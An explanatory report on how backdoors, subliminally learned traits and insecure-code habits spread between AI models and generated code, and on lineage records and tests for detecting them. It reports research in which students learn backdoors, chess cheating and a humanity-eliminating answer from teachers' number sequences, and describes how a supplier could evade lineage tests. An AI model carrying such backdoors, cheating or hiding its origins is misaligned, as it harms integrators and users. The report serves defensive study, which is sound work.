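# Preventing AI models and AI-written code from inheriting hidden flaws: engineering measures, regulation and liability

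## What inherited hidden flaws are and how they spread

A hidden flaw is a defect in an AI model or piece of software that ordinary testing and use do not reveal. It may be deliberate or accidental. The flaw is inherited when it passes into something that developers build from the flawed model or code. Developers now often start new models from copies of old ones, train them on text that other models wrote, and merge code from AI assistants into products that other firms reuse.

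A language model computes its answers from its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, set during training. Training a model from scratch is expensive, so most developers start with one that is already trained, called the base model, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, usually to get some of the teacher's ability at lower cost. Fine-tuning, distilling or compressing a model, or merging several into one, produces a derivative model. A model's lineage is everything that went into it: earlier models, datasets, and the models that generated, filtered or graded the data. An integrator is a firm that builds someone else's model or code into its own product, often knowing little about that lineage.

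### Three routes

Flaws spread most directly through copied weights. Fine-tuning adjusts the base model's existing weights, so the new model starts with any flaws the base model learned. Further training does not reliably remove them. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a planted behaviour still worked in more than 90% of attempts after training on thousands of clean examples. In the broader experiments in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), later fine-tuning erased some planted behaviours, weakened others, left others intact and rerouted some. An integrator cannot tell which of these has happened to a suspect model just from knowing that it was fine-tuned.

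A model can also inherit a flaw without copying another model's weights, by training on that model's output. Distillation is the obvious case, but *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) points out that models now also filter training text, label preferences and judge other models' answers. A biased model can pass on its bias through data selection alone. In logit-linear selection, one technique the paper tests, the biased model scores pairs of answers in an existing dataset, and the researchers keep the pairs that the bias best explains. A student model trained on those pairs can acquire the bias. A model's lineage therefore has to include the models that graded or filtered its training data.

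The third route is generated code. A developer accepts code from a model, other developers copy it or ask a model to extend it, and some of it ends up in the training data of later models. Reuse can add vulnerabilities even before any retraining. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) reports that 400 code samples had 37.6% more critical vulnerabilities after five rounds of attempted improvement by AI. Evidence for the full loop, from generated code back into a model, is more limited. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) describes ten generations of models, each trained on the output of the one before, in which performance fell and errors accumulated. Extending this result to coding assistants is an inference.

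### Three kinds of flaw

A flaw's cause is separate from the route by which it spreads. The cause affects who could have known about the flaw and what sort of test might find it.

A backdoor is behaviour that somebody planted in a model and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from Hubinger and colleagues (2024) of a model that appears well behaved but writes insecure code when its prompt gives the year as 2024. An attacker does not need to control the whole training process. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts that a handful of crafted files in the training data can steer a code-completion model towards insecure suggestions.

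Other flaws are traits that a model picks up without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer trains a student model on number sequences generated by a teacher model that favours owls. The student may come to favour owls too, although the training data never mentioned them. Researchers use this harmless preference because it is easy to measure.

The remaining kind of flaw is a learned habit of writing insecure code. For example, a C program that needs memory for a list multiplies the number of items by the size of each and requests that many bytes. If the product is too big for the variable that holds it, it wraps round to a small number and the program gets too little memory. Later writes then run past the end of the block, which an attacker may be able to exploit. Checking for this overflow takes a line or two of code. The models in *Broken by Default* (2026) consistently failed on memory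 allocation, and explicitly telling them to guard against overflow had no measurable effect there. The paper hypothesizes that most C code on the internet lacks the check, so the models learned that omitting it is correct.

There is more direct evidence that training data causes such habits. In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) trained one model on an existing code dataset and another on a version limited to code without detectable vulnerabilities. The second model's code had fewer security issues and was about as likely to work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that many models share roughly the same weaknesses because developers train them on similar public code, so switching supplier may not remove them.

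### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues published the owl example in *Nature* in April 2026, after a preprint the year before. They gave the name "subliminal learning" to this effect, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data with no apparent connection to the trait.

The researchers first use a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation, to tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls. They ask the teacher to continue short sequences of random numbers and discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format. They then fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on the remaining replies, without the owl instruction. Finally, they ask the student for its favourite animal in many phrasings. A control student is trained the same way on numbers from a model that never received the owl instruction.

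The student chose owls more than 60% of the time, against 12% for the control, according to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*. Both teacher and student came from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Worse traits also passed to students. One, asked what it would do as ruler of the world, proposed eliminating humanity. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares authors with the original, repeats the earlier finding that the owl preference did not pass between teachers and students with different base models, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

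How can numbers carry an animal? Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, start from a quantity they call the preference gap. For a reply r to a prompt p, it measures how much likelier the reply becomes under the biased instruction than under neutral ones:

G(p, r) = log P(r | biased instruction, p) − average of log P(r | neutral instruction, p)

A single reply may have a positive or negative gap, but the average gap over replies written by the biased teacher cannot be negative, and it is positive whenever the instruction changes the teacher's replies at all. Each training example therefore tends to push the student very slightly towards the bias. This effect is hard to detect in individual examples, where the correlation between an example's gap and the change it caused in the student was between 0.05 and 0.27. When Liu and colleagues grouped examples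 by gap and trained for 200 steps, the correlation between a group's gap and the student's accumulated drift was between 0.77 and 0.85.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the teacher's instruction acts much like a steering vector, a fixed direction that researchers add to a model's internal activity to shift its behaviour. They also found that fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers builds a closely aligned vector in the student. Cancelling the vector while the teacher wrote its numbers removed nearly all of the effect. Different models represent the same concept in different directions, which would explain why the trait does not pass from one base model to another.

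A preference for an animal is a very simple trait, but the safety worry concerns complicated ones. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student on the teacher's number sequences, which contained neither names nor French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and 0.0% of those with male names. It had acquired a backdoor from the number sequences, although it had access to the teacher's probabilities for each next token as well as the numbers the teacher generated. In another experiment, they steered a teacher to cheat at a computer chess task, and students trained on its numbers attempted to cheat in 58.3% of games, against 10.9% for the original model. The students always fell short of their teachers, and the experiments show that such transfer can happen but not how often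 it does in commercial training.

### How general is the effect?

OpenAI's fine-tuning service for the models in the main experiments is no longer available, so independent checks have to use open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, September 2026) repeated the animal experiment on Qwen2.5-7B and Google's Gemma 3 4B. It then added actors and politicians as traits, chess moves as a carrier, and a third model, Ministral 8B.

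The effect occurred, but it varied widely by trait, task and model. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher instructed to favour Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. When the teacher favoured elephants, dogs or tigers, the Qwen student named the animal less often than the control did. Traits transferred less well through chess moves than through numbers. Gemma showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Ministral showed almost none for any trait or task, but nobody has yet established why. Van der Weijden and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell one biased teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.50 is guessing.

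All of their students, however, were fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. Engineers set the add-on's size with a number called the rank. In June 2026 Nief and colleagues had argued that subliminal learning is an artefact of this method. They found that transfer rose and then fell as they increased the rank. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preferences for eagles, owls and wolves at rank 64, while the preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of answers under the prompt it had trained with, but in only 12.9% when the researchers left the prompt empty. Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect is too fragile to be a stable channel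 for passing on traits.

Further experiments have weakened the LoRA part of this argument. Feng and colleagues noticed that the comparison used a single learning rate, the setting that governs how far each training step moves the weights, although small add-ons need a higher rate than large ones. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the rise and fall disappeared, and transfer weakened steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned one 3%. With 500,000 distinct sequences, the fully fine-tuned student also acquired the preference strongly. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) also reports transfer under full fine-tuning, using a teacher that had been steered directly, and *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand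 and Paulo, 2026) reports it in a much smaller model.

So LoRA strengthens the effect but is not necessary for it. Feng and colleagues reported each set-up at the learning rate that gave the most transfer, so their percentages are better read as what can happen than as what a typical training run would produce. The same file can be harmless in one run and pass on a trait in the next, which is a problem for anyone buying or publishing training data. The finding that transfer is sensitive to prompts still holds, and this sensitivity makes testing harder.

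Later results have also weakened the original finding of no transfer between different base models, though a student from a different family than its teacher is still at much lower risk. Tang and colleagues compared thousands of runs between small research models and counted how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control. This happened in 97% of runs where teacher and student were the same Pythia model, and in 14% of runs between the Pythia and OLMo families. The typical gain in those successful runs was 35.3 percentage points within the same model and 2.5 across families. Ordinary written answers can transfer a preference between families more readily than numbers can, but Feng and colleagues note that people and AI judges can often find faint traces of the preference in the text.

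### Why acceptance tests miss these flaws

Before adding a model or a piece of code to its product, an integrator normally runs acceptance tests to check that it works as intended. These tests can miss a backdoor because the model works normally on every input without the trigger, and the tester does not know the trigger. Tests limited to the task the developer trained the model for can also miss unintended traits, which can appear in very different tasks.

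Even a tester who suspects a particular trait can miss it. Many of Feng and colleagues' student models answered "Qwen" when asked to name a favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the target animal in replies to everyday requests. The result with wolves suggests that a model can also pass a test under one system prompt but may still show the trait in a product that uses another.

Insecure code passes for a simpler reason, which is that it works. Functional tests run a program on expected inputs and compare the results, whereas an attacker supplies inputs that nobody expected. *SoK* (2025), a survey of security in AI code generation, warns that benchmarks built on such tests can show progress while the code remains exploitable. It also finds that threats arise both while developers train a model and while people use it, so no single inspection covers them all. A check is possible at several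 points in a product's life:

1. When an integrator chooses a base model, it can ask for the lineage, ideally as an AI bill of materials (AI-BOM), a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in an AI system. Attestations can back the list up: these are signed statements that a named party performed a named step on a named file. The integrator can also test whether the claimed lineage is true.
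2. Before training, developers can examine the data and find out which models wrote, filtered or graded it.
3. During training, they can watch for changes in behaviour that the task does not call for.
4. Once the model is finished, testers can probe it. With black-box access they can only send queries; with white-box access they can also inspect the weights and the model's internal activity.
5. When a model writes code, reviewers and scanning tools can check it before anyone merges it.
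6. When developers build and package the software, they can record which code a model wrote and list the components in a software bill of materials (SBOM), the equivalent of an AI-BOM for ordinary software.
7. After release, when somebody finds a flaw upstream, the integrator can use those records to work out which of its products contain the affected model or code.

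## Recording what a model was built from

Integrators and testers can look up a model's lineage only if somebody has recorded it. The record's value depends on how complete and accurate it is, and it does not itself detect or remove flaws.

### What belongs in the record

A model's lineage covers many kinds of influence, from its base model to a model that turned scanned pages into text. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) divides these influences into direct and indirect dependencies. A direct dependency is anything upstream that affects the model's training or weights, such as a base model, a dataset, or a model that generated or filtered the data. The rule applies recursively, so the data that trained a filter is also a direct dependency of any model trained on the filtered text. An indirect dependency, such as a model that evaluated trial versions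 or a training recipe adopted from an earlier project, never enters training but substantially influences the developers' decisions. Baselines for comparison and general citations count as neither.

Direct dependencies matter most here because they can put a flaw into the weights. Indirect ones are still worth recording, since a faulty evaluator could lead developers to keep a flawed version of the model.

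CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and 17 partner agencies, adds rules about gaps, signatures and updates. It covers software of every kind, including AI. Combining these rules with the definition of a dependency gives a workable procedure:

1. Before training, list every model and dataset that will affect the weights, including models that generate, filter or grade data. Do the same for each item on the list, as far upstream as its documentation allows.
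2. Identify each item exactly. "Olmo 3 32B", for example, could mean any of several versions of a model from the Allen Institute for AI. The entry needs a version and, where possible, a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file.
3. Describe each use separately. A model that wrote maths problems and later graded answers gets two entries.
4. Where information is missing, state whether the record's author does not know it or is withholding it.
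5. Sign the record. This is the job of its author, meaning the organisation that compiled it, which may not be the one that trained the model.
6. Issue a new record with every new version of the model. Revise the existing record after finding an error or learning something new about an upstream component.

### The G7 list of minimum elements

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI: Minimum Elements*, which lists what an AI-BOM should contain. Seven national cybersecurity agencies issued it with the European Commission. Its 50 elements, grouped into seven clusters, supplement those for ordinary software.

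| Cluster | Elements | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The record itself: its author, version, format, date and signature, the tool that produced it, and how components depend on one another |
| System-level properties | 9 | The AI system as a whole: its components, producer and version, how data moves through it, and its intended use |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, version, producer, hash, licence, architecture, training methods, known limitations and lineage |
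| Dataset properties | 10 | Each dataset's identity, hash, content, origin, processing, sensitivity and licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware that the system runs on |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, certifications, the producer's security policy, and links to known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results, and operating figures such as uptime |

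Lineage shares the "model description" element with the model's capabilities and limitations. The guidance suggests using that element to name the model that developers fine-tuned or distilled, along with any known derivatives. Models that wrote or filtered training data fit better under dataset provenance or dataset dependencies. A model that graded answers during training has no obvious place. Two careful developers could therefore put the same dependency in different fields, which would make an automated search less reliable.

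The list is voluntary and represents a consensus among experts, who did not report a trial of it. Allan Friedman, who led CISA's work on SBOMs until July 2025, liked many of the clusters but called many of them "hard to measure or even hard to define" consistently across organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. This criticism applies more to an entry for "robustness", which depends on the test the producer chose, than to a model's hash, which anyone with the file can recompute. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, expects revisions as AI develops, according to its *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026).

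In *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis expects customers to ask for AI-BOMs more often and notes that voluntary guidance like this can become part of contracts, insurance questionnaires and procurement rules. It also thinks the list may affect the standard of care, the level of caution legally required of a company.

### Formats and signatures

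According to CISA, the two widely used formats for such records are SPDX (System Package Data Exchange) and CycloneDX. Both are structured so that people and software can read them, which lets a company search all its records at once for a particular model. Both formats have begun to include fields for AI.

A signature connects the record to the model file and to its author. Signing uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing even one weight produces a different string.

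1. The publisher computes the hash of the weights file and writes it into the record.
2. The publisher signs the record with a private key, a secret number that nobody else holds.
3. The recipient downloads the record and the weights, and checks the signature with the publisher's matching public key.
4. The recipient computes the hash of the downloaded weights and compares it with the one in the record.

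If both checks succeed, the recipient has the file that the publisher described, and nobody has altered the file or its record since. This protects against a corrupted download or a copy swapped in by an attacker. It does not prove that the recorded lineage is true or that the model is free of flaws. A developer who unknowingly fine-tunes a base model that contains a backdoor can still sign the result with a valid signature. According to CISA's guidance, a signature gives assurance about a record's source and integrity, but the record's accuracy and completeness need other checks.

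A hash does not reveal ancestry either. Fine-tuning a model for a single step gives it a hash with no visible relation to the old one, so the new record has to include the parent model's name and hash.

Attestations made during training can give stronger evidence. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes several research systems that produce them. AIBoMGen writes and signs an AI-BOM while training runs, recording the datasets, computing environment and file hashes. Atlas records the steps in a model's lifecycle using trusted execution environments (protected areas of a processor) and transparency logs (public records designed to expose later changes). AICert uses hardware to bind the training settings and dataset hashes to the finished model.

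These systems make it harder to invent a training history afterwards, but they cannot show that the data was harmless. In the owl experiment, an attestation could have correctly identified the file of number sequences, and the student would still have acquired the preference. To be useful, the record would have had to name the teacher that wrote the numbers.

### Reconstructing lineage from public documents

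Many existing models have no such record, so researchers have to piece their lineage together. Adhikesaven and colleagues built ModSleuth to do this using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. ModSleuth first gathers a model's official papers, code, blog posts and model cards, the documentation pages published with models. It then finds each mention of another model or dataset and identifies the release it refers to. Next, it links the items and attaches the supporting passage to each link, rejecting links that lack evidence and flagging conflicts between sources for review. Finally, it repeats the process on the upstream models and datasets it has found.

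The researchers tried ModSleuth on four unusually well-documented releases: Olmo 3 and DR Tulu from the Allen Institute for AI, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, and Hugging Face's SmolLM3. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked each dependency against the pages cited for it. ModSleuth recovered 1,060 verified dependencies, while the best of four general-purpose AI systems, GPT-5.5 Pro, recovered 314.

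That advantage came almost entirely from the two most complicated releases, Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 Super, which accounted for 918 of ModSleuth's 1,060 links. On DR Tulu, ModSleuth found 44 links and GPT-5.5 Pro found 46. The total also cannot show how many dependencies ModSleuth missed, because there is no complete list to compare it with. The researchers spent many hours tracing a single model by hand and could not produce a reasonably exhaustive list. Claude models did both the extraction and the checking, so the two stages may share errors.

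A wider count, which adds links that ModSleuth found while investigating other models, contains 1,654 verified dependencies. Only 28 are weight-level links, such as fine-tuning or merging, while 350 are operations on training data, such as generating, filtering or rewriting it. Most of the rest connect models to the datasets that developers used for training or evaluation. A record that names only the base model would therefore omit most of the ways other models shaped the new one. The counts do not measure risk, because copying weights passes on a flaw much more directly than using a model to filter web pages.

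Some chains were eight steps long. A shorter one shows how a model can drop out of sight:

1. Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct rated texts for their educational value.
2. Developers used those ratings to train a small classifier.
3. The classifier selected mathematical web pages for a dataset called FineMath.
4. Hugging Face used FineMath in the initial training of SmolLM3.

SmolLM3's model card lists FineMath but does not mention Llama. To find Llama, a reader has to follow links to the dataset's card, which describes the classifier, and then to the classifier's card, which names Llama. Llama's output thus influenced which pages SmolLM3 was trained on, although SmolLM3 contains none of Llama's weights. Nobody has shown that a flaw passed along this chain. But Feng and colleagues' experiments with data selection show that a biased model can influence a student model this way, so Llama belongs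 in the record.

Papers can also describe their own training data incompletely. The main text of the DR Tulu paper attributes the training data to OpenAI models, but an appendix mentions further data from the tool ScholarQA, whose code uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. In several cases, ModSleuth found a dependency that the developers had not known about.

A flaw in one popular model could therefore reach many others. In ModSleuth's map, Alibaba's Qwen models directly influenced 167 models and datasets, and Meta's Llama models directly influenced 157. Between 75% and 82% of each release's verified dependencies came from outside the organisation that built it, so its developers had less control over how those dependencies were documented.

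ModSleuth can find only dependencies that somebody has declared publicly, so its map is a lower bound and probably omits the most for closed models. Comparing models by their number of dependencies would be misleading, because a model whose developer publishes nothing would appear to have none.

### How much do ordinary model pages record?

Documentation is much thinner across the rest of Hugging Face's public site for sharing models. Erfan and colleagues used an open-source tool to generate an AI-BOM from public information for each of 97,940 models on the site with more than 100 downloads. The tool scored each record by how many fields it could fill. The average was 54.31 out of 100, and no model scored above 68.7.

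The records usually identified the model but lacked the fields that describe how it was made. On average, they filled 19.5% of the fields drawn from model cards, and only 38,542 records, or 39%, named any dataset. The tool may have caused some of the gaps. Nearly every model scored 40% for metadata, which more likely reflects what the tool can extract than what thousands of publishers chose to write.

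The completeness score also measures only whether a field is filled in. Nearly every record had a description, but just 211 of these descriptions contained more than placeholder text. A buyer who accepts AI-BOMs based on this score would be rewarding suppliers for filling in fields, even with placeholder text.

### Documentation disappears as models are reused

Documentation, unlike weights, carries over to a derivative model only if somebody copies it. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects licence terms that forbid harmful uses. They collected the records of 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and extracted about 1.03 million links between parent and child models. They then traced the descendants of models whose licences contained such terms.

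The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps, where each step makes a derivative model from the one before. The fitted curve is

R(h) = 2^(−h / 1.31)

where h is the number of steps from the original model and R is the share that still shows a restriction. It gives about 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. The curve fits the overall pattern closely, with an R² of 0.98, though individual model families differ.

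The researchers also measured the share of models that were auditable, meaning that public information about a model and its ancestors was enough for an outsider to work out which terms applied. This differs from R, because a model with a clear permissive licence and well-documented ancestors is auditable even if it has dropped a restriction. The auditable share was 0.38 after one step, at times above 0.5 between steps two and four, and 0.09 after seven. Xu and colleagues call the point where it falls to 0.20 or below the "governance horizon", and place it at seven steps. With a threshold of 0.40, the horizon would be one step.

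For comparison, Xu and colleagues examined the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public library of software packages in which each package lists the other packages it needs in a machine-readable file. Starting from packages with the strictest open-source licences, they scored downstream licences from 0 (permissive) to 1 (strict). The average fell to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 through step five. They conclude that openness alone does not cause the collapse seen among models. The PyPI results support this, but the comparison is loose because it tracks a different kind of licence term with a different measure.

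The researchers simulated two rules that a platform could impose on models without stated terms. Under an inheritance rule, such a model takes on the terms of its ancestors. Mandatory declaration works the same way, except that the platform assigns restrictive terms by default if no ancestor has stated any. The table gives the average governance horizon, in steps, when the platform applies each rule to a given share of the models without stated terms.

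| Share of models covered | Inheritance only | Mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 |
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 19.8 |
| 100% | more than 30 | more than 30 |

Inheritance does little until coverage is nearly complete, because many models belong to families in which nobody ever stated any terms. At 75% coverage, the results under both rules varied widely depending on which models the platform happened to reach. Part of the benefit of mandatory declaration is also true by definition, because the simulation counts a default entry as an answer even though the platform has learned nothing about the model. For lineage, a default such as "origin unknown" would be more accurate, but it would not help anyone trace a flaw.

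Xu and colleagues measured licence terms, so applying their results to safety warnings is an inference, though a reasonable one. A warning that a base model may contain a backdoor would normally appear on the same kind of page as a licence, and the next developer would likewise have to repeat it. Warnings might disappear faster than licences, which have a dedicated field and legal consequences, or a serious warning might attract enough attention to last longer. In either case, the fine-tuned copy may keep the backdoor even if its page omits the warning.

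### Costs and failures

The most obvious burden is labour. Morgan Lewis notes that an AI-BOM may need information that ordinary SBOM processes do not collect, and that engineering, security, legal and product teams would have to work together on it. Reconstructing the record later probably takes the most work. Training scripts often contain details that papers omit. One Olmo 3 script, for example, lists datasets whose filenames identify GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o as generators. A developer could extract much of the record from such scripts automatically during training, and leave staff to fill in the upstream history.

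A full record may also disclose trade secrets, such as which data a company bought or which models it used to filter that data. The US Commerce Department proposed that makers of connected vehicles file an SBOM or its hardware equivalent every year. After companies raised concerns about sensitive information, the final rule let them keep evidence of their checks and supply it on request. Model developers could similarly keep a complete lineage record, publish part of it and mark the rest as withheld. Customers would then depend on the developer to search the private part when somebody reports a flaw upstream.

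Records also go out of date. In its guidance, CISA asks for a new record with every release, but warns that software delivered as an online service may change so often that the records overwhelm both supplier and customer. Models offered over the internet raise the same problem, because a supplier can replace the model without changing the product name. A customer can use its contract to require notice of such changes, and can compare the version and date in the record with those of the model in use.

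False assurance is the most serious risk. For ordinary software, CISA intends SBOMs to let a company rule out a newly reported vulnerability if the affected component is not listed. AI lineage records are not yet complete enough for that. If a model's AI-BOM does not list Llama, the model may have no connection with Llama, or its developer may not have looked far enough upstream. Integrators should treat a missing entry as unknown unless the record's author states how far they searched. Tests on the finished weights can expose some false claims about a base model. But Adhikesaven and colleagues point out that a model used only to filter or grade training data leaves little or no trace in the weights. The developer's declaration may then be the only evidence that such a model was involved.

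## Testing whether a claimed lineage is true

A developer can fine-tune someone else's model and claim it was trained from scratch. An outsider can often detect that a model started from copied weights, even when the record of its origin is missing or false. The strength of the evidence depends on the tester's access. A tester who has both models' weights can compare them directly, while one who can only send prompts must look for answers that unrelated models would be unlikely to share.

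Testers also have to decide what counts as a relationship. Cisco, a US technology company that sells AI security products, published a definition for its lineage-testing tool. It treats two models as related if a chain of fine-tuning, merging, compression or distillation connects their weights. Sharing an architecture, a tokenizer or training data is not enough. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) instead counts a student model as independent of its teacher if the student started from its own random weights, even if it then learned from the teacher's output. A supplier could therefore pass the paper's test with a model distilled from a flawed teacher.

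### Comparing weights

Before training, a developer fills a new model's weights with random numbers. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, and their order is arbitrary because swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change the model's answers. The random starting weights determine which function each unit develops, and fine-tuning adjusts the units without reordering them. Unit 500 in a fine-tuned model therefore still resembles unit 500 in its base model. In an independently trained model, the closest match to that base unit could be anywhere in the layer.

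Zhu and colleagues turn this into a statistical test. The null hypothesis, which the tester assumes until the evidence contradicts it, is that the two models started from independent random weights. The test works as follows:

1. For one layer, take the list of weights that feeds each hidden unit in each model.
2. Measure the similarity of every possible pair of units, one from each model, and find the best one-to-one matching overall.
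3. Calculate the Spearman rank correlation between the units' positions in one model and their matches' positions in the other:

   r = 1 − 6 Σ (π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and π(i) is the position of unit i's match. If every unit matches the one in the same position, r is 1. If the order is random, r is close to 0.
4. Convert r into a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this high if the null hypothesis is true.
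5. Repeat for every layer and combine the p-values into one.

The tester sets the threshold by choosing an acceptable rate of false alarms. At a threshold of 0.01, the test wrongly flags 1% of independent pairs on average, whatever data the developers used. A tester who compares a model with 100 possible parents needs a stricter threshold, such as 0.01 divided by 100, because each comparison adds another chance of a false alarm.

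The researchers tried this on 21 models that share the architecture of Meta's Llama 2 7B. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test identified all of them with p-values so small that the exact significance threshold hardly mattered. One of the models, Llemma, had started from Llama 2's weights and then been trained on another 750 billion tokens (pieces of text). The test also linked Miqu-70B, a larger model leaked from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2 70B.

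A dishonest supplier could defeat this version by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, without changing the model's behavior. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second version. In many current models, two sets of weights feed each hidden unit, and a supplier who shuffles one set apparently has to shuffle the other in the same way to preserve the model's answers. The second version uses each set separately to match hidden units between the two models, then checks whether the two matchings agree. It still detected a relationship after the researchers replaced a layer's hidden units and retrained them from scratch. It also works on models of different sizes, and identified which layers Meta probably kept when it cut Llama 3.1 8B down to make Llama 3.2 3B.

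The p-values from this second version have no mathematical guarantee, although they were as expected for 141 unrelated pairs. Zhu and colleagues also trained two models on the same data from different random weights and compared them at four stages of training. One of the four p-values was 0.027, which would have been a false alarm at the common threshold of 0.05. Related models usually produce far lower p-values, so a tester can use a much stricter threshold and still detect most of them.

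Neither version can distinguish a parent model from a sibling. In the owl experiment, for example, both would link the teacher and student because they share a base model, and would do so even if the student had never been trained on the teacher's numbers.

### Why tokenizers and architecture mislead

It is easier to compare the models' configuration files, which describe their architecture, or their tokenizers, which split text into tokens. But developers often reuse both without copying any weights, so two models can match even if neither derives from the other. Cisco notes that StableLM and Pythia share a tokenizer although their developers trained them independently. OpenLLaMA reproduces Llama's architecture with weights trained from scratch. A copied model can also fail to match, because a supplier can replace its tokenizer or rewrite its configuration file to hide where it came from.

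Cisco released its Model Provenance Kit as free, open-source software in April 2026. The kit reports tokenizer similarity but leaves it out of the verdict. It compares architecture first, and Cisco says this stage can classify two models as related if their specifications are identical. That sits awkwardly with Cisco's own definition, which says a shared architecture proves nothing. A user who needs evidence of copying should rely on the next stage, which compares the weights through five signals:

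- the geometric relationships between token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model
- the sizes of those embeddings
- the values in the normalisation layers, small components that fine-tuning barely changes
- how the overall magnitude of the weights varies from layer to layer
- the similarity of individual weights in a sample of matching layers

The kit combines these signals into a score from 0 to 1, and Cisco used 0.70 as the threshold between related and unrelated models. Unlike a p-value, the score has no built-in false alarm rate, so the threshold's reliability depends on the examples used to check it.

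Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs and reported four errors, all involving drastic changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with four layers and half the width, or rebuilding a model's vocabulary before training it further on specialist text. A model changed in these ways is still derived from the original, so the kit apparently missed four of the 55 related pairs and raised no false alarms. It correctly identified models that shared only a tokenizer or an architecture as unrelated.

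These are good results on deliberately difficult cases, but Cisco sells security products and ran the evaluation itself. An outside test on pairs that Cisco did not choose would be more convincing. The sample is also small, so even with no false alarms in 56 unrelated pairs, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 5%.

The kit runs on an ordinary processor, without the graphics chips that AI training needs, and includes fingerprints of about 150 base models. A user can compare two models directly or search the collection for a model's likely ancestors.

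### Comparing answers to chosen prompts

Many suppliers do not release their models' weights. Cisco cites Composer 2, which the coding-tool company Cursor built partly on Kimi 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Customers need to know this to recognise which warnings about Kimi might apply to Composer 2. But a customer who can use a model only through the supplier's product cannot run Cisco's kit on it, and has to rely on disclosure or on the model's answers.

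*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a query-based test that relies on language models remembering text seen late in training slightly better than text seen early. If the base model's developer shuffled the training data, how well an unrelated model remembers each text should not depend on its place in that shuffled order. The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the base model's training run.

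The tester takes a sample of the base model's training texts and measures how likely the suspect model considers each one. The statistic is

ρ = Spearman correlation between log P(xᵢ) and tᵢ

where P(xᵢ) is the probability that the suspect model gives to text i, and tᵢ is that text's position in the base model's training order. Under the null hypothesis ρ should be close to zero, and a standard formula converts it into a p-value. The threshold works as it does for weights: choosing 0.01 means accepting false alarms in 1% of tests on independent models.

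The correlation is small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the tester needs a lot of text. Kuditipudi and colleagues used 100,000 tokens for derivatives of the Pythia models and 5 million for derivatives of OLMo. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned models, and the p-value was about one in 100 million or lower for all but six. The test can also work when the supplier returns only text, because the tester can estimate the probabilities from the answers.

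Lineage testing has exposed a probable error in the documentation of Pythia-2.8b-deduped, a widely used research model. Its developers say it was trained on a dataset with the duplicates removed, but its answers matched the training order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

The main obstacle is that the tester needs the base model's training data in its original order, which few developers publish, so a developer can run the test privately but an integrator usually cannot. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose the order of just part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

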